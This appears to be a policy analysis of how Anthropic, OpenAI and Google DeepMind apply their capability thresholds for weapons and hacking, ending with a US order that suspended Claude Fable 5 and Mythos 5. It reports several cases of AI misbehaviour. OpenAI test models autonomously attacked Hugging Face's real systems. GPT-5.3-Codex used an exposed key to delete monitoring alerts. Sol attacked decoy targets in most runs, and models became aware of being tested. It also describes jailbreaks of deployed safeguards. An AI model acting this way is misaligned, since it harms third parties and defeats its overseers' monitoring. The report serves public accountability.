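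Anthropic also dropped its commitment not to train or release a model whose risks it could not keep acceptable. GovAI considered this the most worrying change because it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. But GovAI also noted a flaw in the old policy: Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, since reaching one could have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause. GovAI cautiously favoured the rewrite, partly because it preferred candour about limits to promises that Anthropic would not keep, though it pointed out that the company would still largely be assessing its own work.

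A weaker penalty for declaring that a model has reached a threshold should make honest declarations easier, but it also means that a declaration protects the public less. The burden of ASL-3 was small enough for Anthropic to apply it on suspicion, and nobody has shown that a company would do the same with safeguards that would delay it by months.

### The thresholds in late 2026

The policy in force since July 2026 has two weapons thresholds, both limited to chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, for non-novel weapons, is similar to the 2025 threshold. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic commits to safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for such models.

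The higher threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The main obstacle to making one today is a shortage of experts, since only hundreds of people in the world have the necessary skill. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace such an expert on a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic would then extend its ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on how to detect such threats early. It recommends stricter measures for the industry, including security that could probably withstand well-resourced attackers, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

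In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. The company's strongest models are closer to the higher one. Anthropic releases each of them as Mythos, which is open only to vetted users, and as Fable, which has extra safeguards and is open to everyone. It judged that Mythos 5, one of the models later covered by a US government order, fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again placed Mythos 5.1 above the lower threshold and below the higher one, "with some uncertainty". In November 2026 it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either.

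Anthropic handled doubt about these models differently from doubt about Opus 4. In May 2025 it treated a model as above a threshold if it could not clearly place the model below it. In 2026 it left models below the novel-weapons threshold although it was unsure they belonged there. This difference matters less in practice than it might seem, because Fable's biological safeguards apply either way. But the higher designation would also commit Anthropic to covering more uses and warning policymakers about specific threats, and both would be most useful before a model can replace a leading expert. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with the placement of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance.

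## OpenAI's High and Critical designations, from ChatGPT agent to Astra

OpenAI made its first precautionary designation in July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It put biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent without having shown that the product needed them. It took the same precaution over hacking ability with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and Astra that August. Astra is the only one of the three that OpenAI later confirmed had crossed the threshold.

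### What High and Critical mean

The Preparedness Framework has two thresholds in each of three areas. OpenAI defined them in April 2025, roughly as follows.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process with laboratory equipment and no human intervention |
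| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

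A hardened system has extra layers of defence, as current web browsers and operating systems do. OpenAI's leadership decides each rating on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, and must protect the model against theft. If the model is rated High for hacking ability, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developers' intentions, before using it on a large scale internally. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, which it had not done as of April 2025. The misalignment rule led to a public dispute in February 2026, and the halt rule was first tested that August.

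### Biology: treated as High, still unconfirmed

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High. The company thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. It was already running early versions of the safeguards on models such as o3, which it still rated below High. It conceded that its assessments depended on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon.

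ChatGPT agent followed a month later. It could research a question across many websites, operate a browser and run programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated it as High anyway, because earlier models were already close to the threshold and several small improvements could together bring a model over it.

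The test results do show small improvements:

- On virology questions with images, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models.
- On finding errors in published laboratory procedures, it had the best score so far but stayed below the median expert's 42%.
- On questions about practical know-how, it beat 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but not the 80% that experts reached when their most common answers were pooled.
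- SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found it about as capable as o3 except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten such questions that o3 usually got wrong, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. The experts expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because these people already had laboratory experience and judgement. A beginner would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. So the clearest benefit was for people more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's definition.

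The argument from small steps is still good, because a developer that compares each model only with the previous one could pass a threshold without ever seeing a large jump. But the argument gives no way to choose the step at which to act, and o3 had done about as well on most of these tests without being designated. The timing probably depended as much on the safeguards being ready as on anything new in the results.

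OpenAI has treated its main models as High in biology ever since, including the GPT-5 series. More than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave these results for the tests it uses to judge whether a model may be High:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
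| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Counting them put the model's score above the line on the know-how test, where it refused 16 of the 60 questions. A model that refused every question would score 100%, so a high adjusted score is a reason not to clear a model, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests with scores above the line, the know-how test and the one on unpublished procedures, have become so easy that they no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

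OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", and that laboratory studies with novices might change this. Elsewhere in the same document it writes that Astra "reaches" High in biology, but the first wording comes from the detailed assessment, which is the better guide. The Boston trial with 153 novices, which included several OpenAI models, did not settle the matter. OpenAI was more definite about the Critical threshold. It did not treat Astra as Critical in biology because the model scored below the provisional line on all four tests of the skills needed to design a new biological threat.

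### Hacking: two forecasts, then GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI prepared its first cybersecurity designation more methodically. It studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to operate at scale or avoid detection. It then chose a test for each skill. In "capture the flag" contests, the model solves hacking puzzles written for professionals. CVE-Bench measures how reliably the model finds and exploits real flaws in web applications. In the Cyber Range, the model has to work its way through a simulated network.

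A model had to do well on all three tests to count as High, but doing well did not prove that it had reached that level. The puzzles, for instance, follow scripted paths, and the simulated networks lack the defenders and clutter of a real company's network.

In November 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, below High and predicted that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future". It repeated the forecast on 18 December in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covered GPT-5.2-Codex. That model fell short of High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI reasoned that even occasional mistakes would rule out attacks on the scale it had in mind.

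GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the threshold, but treated it as High because the company could no longer rule that out (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

Some of the margins were narrow. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on the puzzles. On CVE-Bench it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts. The gain was clearer on the Cyber Range, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 9 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But four of the 15 were new. On the 11 that OpenAI had also used in December, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 10, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 9 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

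Outside evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, measured a 72% success rate for GPT-5.3-Codex in finding and exploiting flaws, slightly below the 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The new model also solved none of Irregular's longer attack scenarios. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it kept making progress on hard tasks for tens of hours and discovered new bugs in real software.

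OpenAI deliberately made the designation early, though probably by only a few months. By September it had retired the puzzles and CVE-Bench because newer models did too well on them for the scores to be useful. It had also announced twice that its models were approaching the threshold, so neither users nor its own safety teams should have been surprised.

The publicity omitted this doubt. Fortune (2026) quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Anyone who read only the post would have thought OpenAI had found that the model reached the High level, when it had applied the designation as a precaution.

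The safeguards against misuse were also weaker than the label suggested. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and asked frequent users of its riskier security functions to verify their identity. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 88.8% of the model's risky answers, but about three in four of its alarms were false. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on most of the prohibited requests in a test set. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because it could still detect and ban people who got past the safeguards.

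### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

Five days after the release, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. The group argued that a High rating for hacking required safeguards against misalignment, that OpenAI did not appear to have them, and that the company had therefore violated California's AI safety law. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case as an example of "evading the rules".

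OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model has both High hacking ability and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions towards a harmful result without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy or tended to act against its developers' wishes.

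The framework's wording supports the Midas Project's reading. It requires misalignment safeguards for High hacking ability without any condition, and mentions autonomy only where it describes the risk. OpenAI's reading does fit the requirement's purpose, since a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to do much damage by itself. But a company will have trouble persuading outsiders of an interpretation it offers only when the rule first applies.

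Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company could not rule out long-range autonomy, since by its own admission it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. It had treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that out, yet it took the lack of evidence for autonomy as reassurance. CAISI's observation of tens of hours of steady progress should have made it more cautious. OpenAI also conceded that it checked internal use of the model only after the fact, which could not prevent harm and would not have been adequate for a formal case that internal use was safe.

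### Astra: 25 days from suspicion to designation

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, without human direction (Fortune, 2026). The models were working on ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, when they broke into Hugging Face's real systems. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, but the incident came only weeks before Astra's worrying test results, and OpenAI's responses to the two overlapped.

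On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Axios reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, but OpenAI let work that met its new security requirements continue.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold and many Astra workloads remained paused, but smaller training runs and tests went ahead. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking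 ability.

OpenAI later explained that the two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident. The suspicion about Astra led to the stricter security rules and to monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and gave OpenAI another reason to hold back the largest run, which restarted on 28 August.

The rule to halt development applies to a model that has reached Critical, so whether this satisfied it depends on when the rule took effect. While OpenAI only suspected that the model had reached Critical, a partial slowdown was arguably enough. When OpenAI confirmed the suspicion on 1 September, it also announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Using an early warning to prepare is sensible, but it meant that the company's strictest rule never forced a complete stop. OpenAI also decided for itself when the evidence was conclusive and whether the safeguards were good enough.

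#### The evidence added by September

The test scores that OpenAI published in September show a large gap between Astra and its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking into software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
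| Irregular: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on known flaws in a browser component. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol on this version, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

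The most direct evidence came from attacks on real products in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had broken through the defences of a widely used browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

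These results are impressive, but the definition of Critical refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, and the experts' published results cover only one browser and one operating system. Irregular confirmed that Astra could find serious unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, it reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

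The outside evidence confirms a large increase in ability, but not that Astra strictly met every part of the definition. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as hardened, since Irregular's targets differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI was right to choose the higher rating when in doubt. A model that can take over a current browser in under two days of unaided work is dangerous enough to need the safeguards, even if it still fails against some targets.

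#### Release under a Critical rating

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after the first warning. By then the company had trained the model to refuse more hacking requests, added automatic monitoring for misuse and for unauthorised actions by the model, tightened its own security, and reserved the most advanced hacking functions for approved users.

Four private companies also tested some of these protections by looking for jailbreaks, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. They had more access than an ordinary user, including information on which safeguard had blocked a request, so their result is better evidence than the same result from testers with ordinary access would be. It does not show that no serious jailbreak exists.

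OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Security researchers often build a harmless demonstration attack to prove that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests of such tasks, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders.

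Astra's designation took 25 days to confirm, while the biology designation remained unconfirmed after more than a year. The main reason is probably the difference in available evidence. OpenAI can let a model attack a real browser in isolation and see whether it succeeds, but it has no comparably quick and direct test of whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon.

### Was GPT-5.6 Sol a delayed call?

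The Hugging Face incident raised the possibility that OpenAI had already failed to recognize a model as Critical. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that AI safety experts were asking whether the company had crossed its own red lines. Sol is the obvious candidate, since Astra was not involved.

Even if Sol carried out the attack, that would not show it was Critical. A High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, which describes the incident fairly well. To meet the Critical definition, Sol would have had to devise a new kind of attack against a hardened target or find unknown flaws in many such systems. Its later test results are evidence against a Critical rating, since it solved 15% of Irregular's real-world challenges compared with Astra's 38%. The incident was a good reason to re-examine the rating, because test scores can understate a model's ability and an attacker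 needs only one weak spot, but the published evidence still supports High.

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether a model would attack other targets instead of solving its assigned problem, by placing decoys in the systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs. In a slightly updated version of the test on 22 September, it tried to attack them in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 0.3%. Astra never tried to attack the decoys, although it is more capable at hacking than Sol.

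A model's rating is therefore a poor guide to how safely it will behave when left alone. OpenAI's thresholds rank models by what they can do, and on this test the lower-ranked model was far more likely to do something it should not. Astra had a perfect record, but OpenAI warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. In a simulation of OpenAI staff's coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of tasks, against 2.6% for Sol, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

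An earlier hint of the problem came in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts to finish a Cyber Range exercise. It then found a key that the testers had exposed by mistake, used it to enter the alert system and deleted the alerts. After the testers closed the gap, the model kept trying similar methods. OpenAI had told it to attack the simulated network, so this was not disobedience, but it showed that a capable model under pressure to finish may look for weaknesses in the test itself.

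Protection against the model's own actions came late, then, rather than a higher rating. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which implies that they were not fully in place during the test. It also admitted on 18 August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had tools. On a plain reading, the framework had since February required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use because of the High rating for hacking. Nobody can say whether these would have stopped the attack, and OpenAI could argue that a test run is not "deployment". But they were the High requirements aimed most directly at this danger, and OpenAI had argued that it did not need them yet.

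OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at Sol's level or above. If the monitoring system raises its most urgent alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

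## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds: a warning level below the designation

OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical, then confirmed the designation 25 days later. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has made such warnings routine by setting an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level (CCL). By August 2026, at least five Gemini models had reached an alert threshold. The company concluded that each model was below the CCL itself, though it needed further study to decide on one of them.

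### From a test score to a response plan

According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind sets a critical capability level (CCL) by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. The CCLs cover weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research.

The company then runs "early warning evaluations", tests built around those routes to harm, before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google. It repeats them for later versions that have improved enough to undermine the earlier case that the model's risk was acceptable. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power to approximate what users will build with it.

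The alert threshold comes "marginally earlier" than the CCL. It can be based on test scores, expert judgement or other evidence. The gap between the threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer, which should be wide enough that no model can cross it before the next assessment.

When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the CCL, consulting outside experts if it thinks they are needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards, although the company may instead move the alert threshold if the model is far from the CCL. If the assessment is inconclusive, the company labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. A model that reaches the CCL also needs a safety case, an argument that its safeguards reduce the severe risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept that argument before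 a general release.

The buffer depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a company scores its models from 0 to 100 on a hacking test and puts the CCL at 80. Its models gain 3 points a month, and it assesses them every four months. A model can gain 12 points between assessments, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 68.

Now suppose progress doubles to 6 points a month and the threshold stays at 68. A model that scores 67 doesn't trigger an alert, and four months later its successor scores 91, having passed the CCL about two months earlier without anyone noticing. To prevent this, the company has to lower the alert threshold to 56 or assess its models every two months, and Google DeepMind's framework allows both.

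The buffer between an alert threshold and a critical capability level (CCL) is hard to size in practice, because Google DeepMind ties its full assessments to new models rather than to fixed dates, and ability often jumps from one model to the next. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the framework, it promised to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a CCL. It can do that only if it can predict roughly how large the next jump will be.

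### Gemini 2.5: two alerts and one open question

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach an alert threshold, for hacking. Google released it in late March 2025 without a safety report. In April, Fortune (2025) reported critics' claims that this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Outsiders can make little use of an early warning if they learn of it only after the model is released.

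Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning at once, also reached the alert threshold for hacking. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the company had deployed safeguards against misuse for hacking and was testing more often. In the made-up example, more frequent testing is the remedy that leaves the threshold unchanged.

Deep Think was also the first model to reach the alert threshold for weapons. It scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google DeepMind reported. The main evidence came from 15 experts, seven of them from outside the company, who tried to get help from the model with specific attacks. They then estimated how much it would improve a motivated attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They thought it gave substantial uplift over web searches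 in some parts of the process. The card gives no figures for these estimates.

At the time, a model reached the weapons CCL if it substantially increased a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind could not rule this out for Deep Think and said it needed more study. It released the model on 1 August 2025 with these safeguards:

- measures in the model and the product to block dangerous answers, together with limits on how much each person could use it;
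- automated review of usage after the fact, with people, including weapons specialists, checking whatever it flagged;
- restrictions on abusive accounts, or their removal;
- continuing attempts by its own testers to get past the protections.

Like Anthropic, the company expected an attacker to need many conversations, so monitoring would have many chances to detect the attempt. It also wrote a safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before the launch. This was in substance a precautionary designation, the third by a leading developer in about ten weeks, after Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's for ChatGPT agent.

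By November, Google DeepMind had concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL after all. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) announces this result, but its section on weapons does not present the analysis behind it. The company had rewritten the CCL in September, and the new version covers models that would add to expected harm "at severe scale" by helping attackers with low to medium resources. It is unclear which version the company used to clear Deep Think.

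### Gemini 3: nearly every old test solved, none of the new ones

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached the hacking alert but not the CCL. The main test was a set of challenges written for experienced security professionals, such as building an attack on a known software flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but the company counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

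Google DeepMind had expected this test to become too easy for the models and had commissioned a harder one. The new test's 13 challenges simulate whole attacks, in which the model has to explore a network, break in, explore further and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, even though models had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and one success was enough to complete it. The results were preliminary, but they are reasonable evidence that the model could not yet carry out a serious attack by itself. They are weaker evidence about how much it could help a skilled attacker who handles the difficult steps, which also matters for the CCL.

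On weapons, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached three months earlier, although it beat Deep Think on one set of laboratory biology questions and did about equally well on virology troubleshooting. Google DeepMind explained that its new framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. Outside testing gave some support for a calmer view, finding that the model saved trained users time but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes set them back. The company also had preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, apparently the one in Boston. Still, the change in criteria must explain much of the difference, and anyone who compared only the labels might have thought Gemini was getting worse at biology. The company kept its weapons safeguards in place despite the lower rating.

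Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026 and was stronger at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms, reports in its analysis *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* that the model also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and that the safeguards remained active.

The weapons alert returned in August 2026 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that some of the experts who tested the model got accurate, usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios. The company still concluded "with reasonable confidence" that the model had not reached the CCL, because the average scores were modest and experts had to steer the model towards certain details. The second reason is stronger, because the CCL concerns attackers who may lack that expertise. The average is weak evidence about the most capable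 few, as it was in the Boston trial. Google DeepMind updated its safeguards for weapons and hacking with this release.

### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google released its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, in stages. It went first to selected cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted users access without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

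Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers the CCLs, outside testing and how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks. It also considers whether the model might notice that it is being tested for weapons knowledge and deliberately do badly. It finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although some parts are becoming automated.

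On 28 October Google announced an even stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and advertised its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Google made it available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). A version of Google DeepMind's public index, *Model cards*, with entries up to 5 November lists Argon but not Carbon. So for at least a week after the announcement, the index had no safety assessment of Carbon, even though Google was promoting the model's skill in cybersecurity, the area where its predecessors had set off alerts.

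### Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a second kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. It did so to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). There are two TCLs so far.

| Area | Critical Capability Level | Tracked Capability Level |
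|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps the same attackers enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm |
| Hacking | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Manipulation | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result | None |
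| AI research and misalignment | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI at about the same cost | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |

A TCL is itself a level of danger, while an alert threshold only indicates that a model may be close to a CCL. A model that reaches a TCL needs safeguards and an internal review of the remaining risk before general release, but it does not need a safety case.

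*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the new levels but objects that the two weapons thresholds differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the framework does not explain what these mean in practice. The objection is sound, because without a figure to define the terms, two careful assessors could look at the same test results and disagree about which threshold a model had reached. OpenAI's framework at least defines severe harm in terms of deaths, injuries and dollars.

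Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold for severe harm, but ruled out the TCL for lesser harm. This combination is confusing, but the two findings are compatible if the alert threshold lies below the TCL. In that case, the TCL gave no earlier warning about weapons than the alert did. The TCL's main benefit is a firmer duty to act, because the framework leaves the response to an alert largely to the company's discretion.

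According to the same analysis, the TCL for stealth and situational awareness is vague, and it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model has reached it. Google DeepMind has since partly answered this by placing Gemini 3.7 Flash below the TCL because the model could tell when it was in a test but could not get around the test's restrictions. The TCL's wording is nearly identical to that of a CCL on which Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, so the company in effect moved a critical level down to a tracked one. However, the old CCL was exploratory and, unlike the TCL, had no explicit rules for accepting the risk.

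### What outsiders can learn from an alert

An alert means that Google DeepMind thinks a model may be nearing a CCL, but outsiders have little way of judging how near. For hacking, the company has published scores and verdicts but not the score that triggers an alert. Deep Think reached the alert threshold with 4 of the 12 hardest challenges solved, and Gemini 3 Pro reached it with 11. If the threshold depended only on that test and did not change between the two evaluations, it was 4 or lower. Anthropic, however, published both Opus 4's uplift and the limit it considered acceptable, so readers could see how close the result was and argue about it.

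The hacking alert is also much less informative now, because it applied to Gemini models from 2025 until at least August 2026, while their abilities grew a great deal. It is meant to signal that a model could reach the CCL before the next assessment, but it has stayed in place through several assessments. The company may have set a generous buffer, which would be to its credit, or the September 2025 revision may have put the CCL further away. The earlier version of the CCL required the model to cut the cost of a major attack by a factor of ten or more, which outsiders could at least try to estimate, while the current one depends on the company's own view of expected harm.

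Google DeepMind withheld the weapons scenarios it used for Deep Think to prevent misuse, which is justified because publishing them could help an attacker. That reason hardly applies to the alert threshold for a hacking test that Gemini 3 Pro had almost completely solved. Google DeepMind says on its website that its safety reports contain the "full results" of its evaluations, but a score is hard to interpret without the threshold.

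Google DeepMind promises governments little at the alert stage. Under its framework, it "aims" to share relevant information with them, which may include test results and plans for safeguards, if a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. An alert alone does not meet this condition, and neither does reaching a CCL if the company judges its own safeguards sufficient. In that judgement, it may take into account that a competitor already offers a similarly capable model with weaker protections, on the grounds that its own release would then add little risk. The framework does not specify who inside Google can block a release or when the company must consult outside experts, so for now the public learns of an alert mainly from the model card, whenever Google publishes it.

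## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government intervention had previously suspended general access to an AI model. The department had no published tier in which to place the models, but the order worked like a designation because it singled them out as riskier than other models and imposed legal duties on that basis.

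### Three days on the market

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards, to everyone. It released Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic saying that the company had told the government about the release several times and nobody objected.

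Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026), who give this account in *The week that changed AI*, add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, but Axios did not give their names or their evidence.

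The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source described a 1 pm call in which the company was told to take down both models within 90 minutes and was given no details of the threat.

The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. This requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By 10 pm it had switched off both models for all customers, while its older models stayed available.

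### What the bypass showed

That evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. It said it had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It considered the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It added that its own staff, the US and UK governments and private companies had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

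Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the Amazon report. In her view, the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending software ask every day. Her opinion carries some weight because she had read the report, although Anthropic showed it to her.

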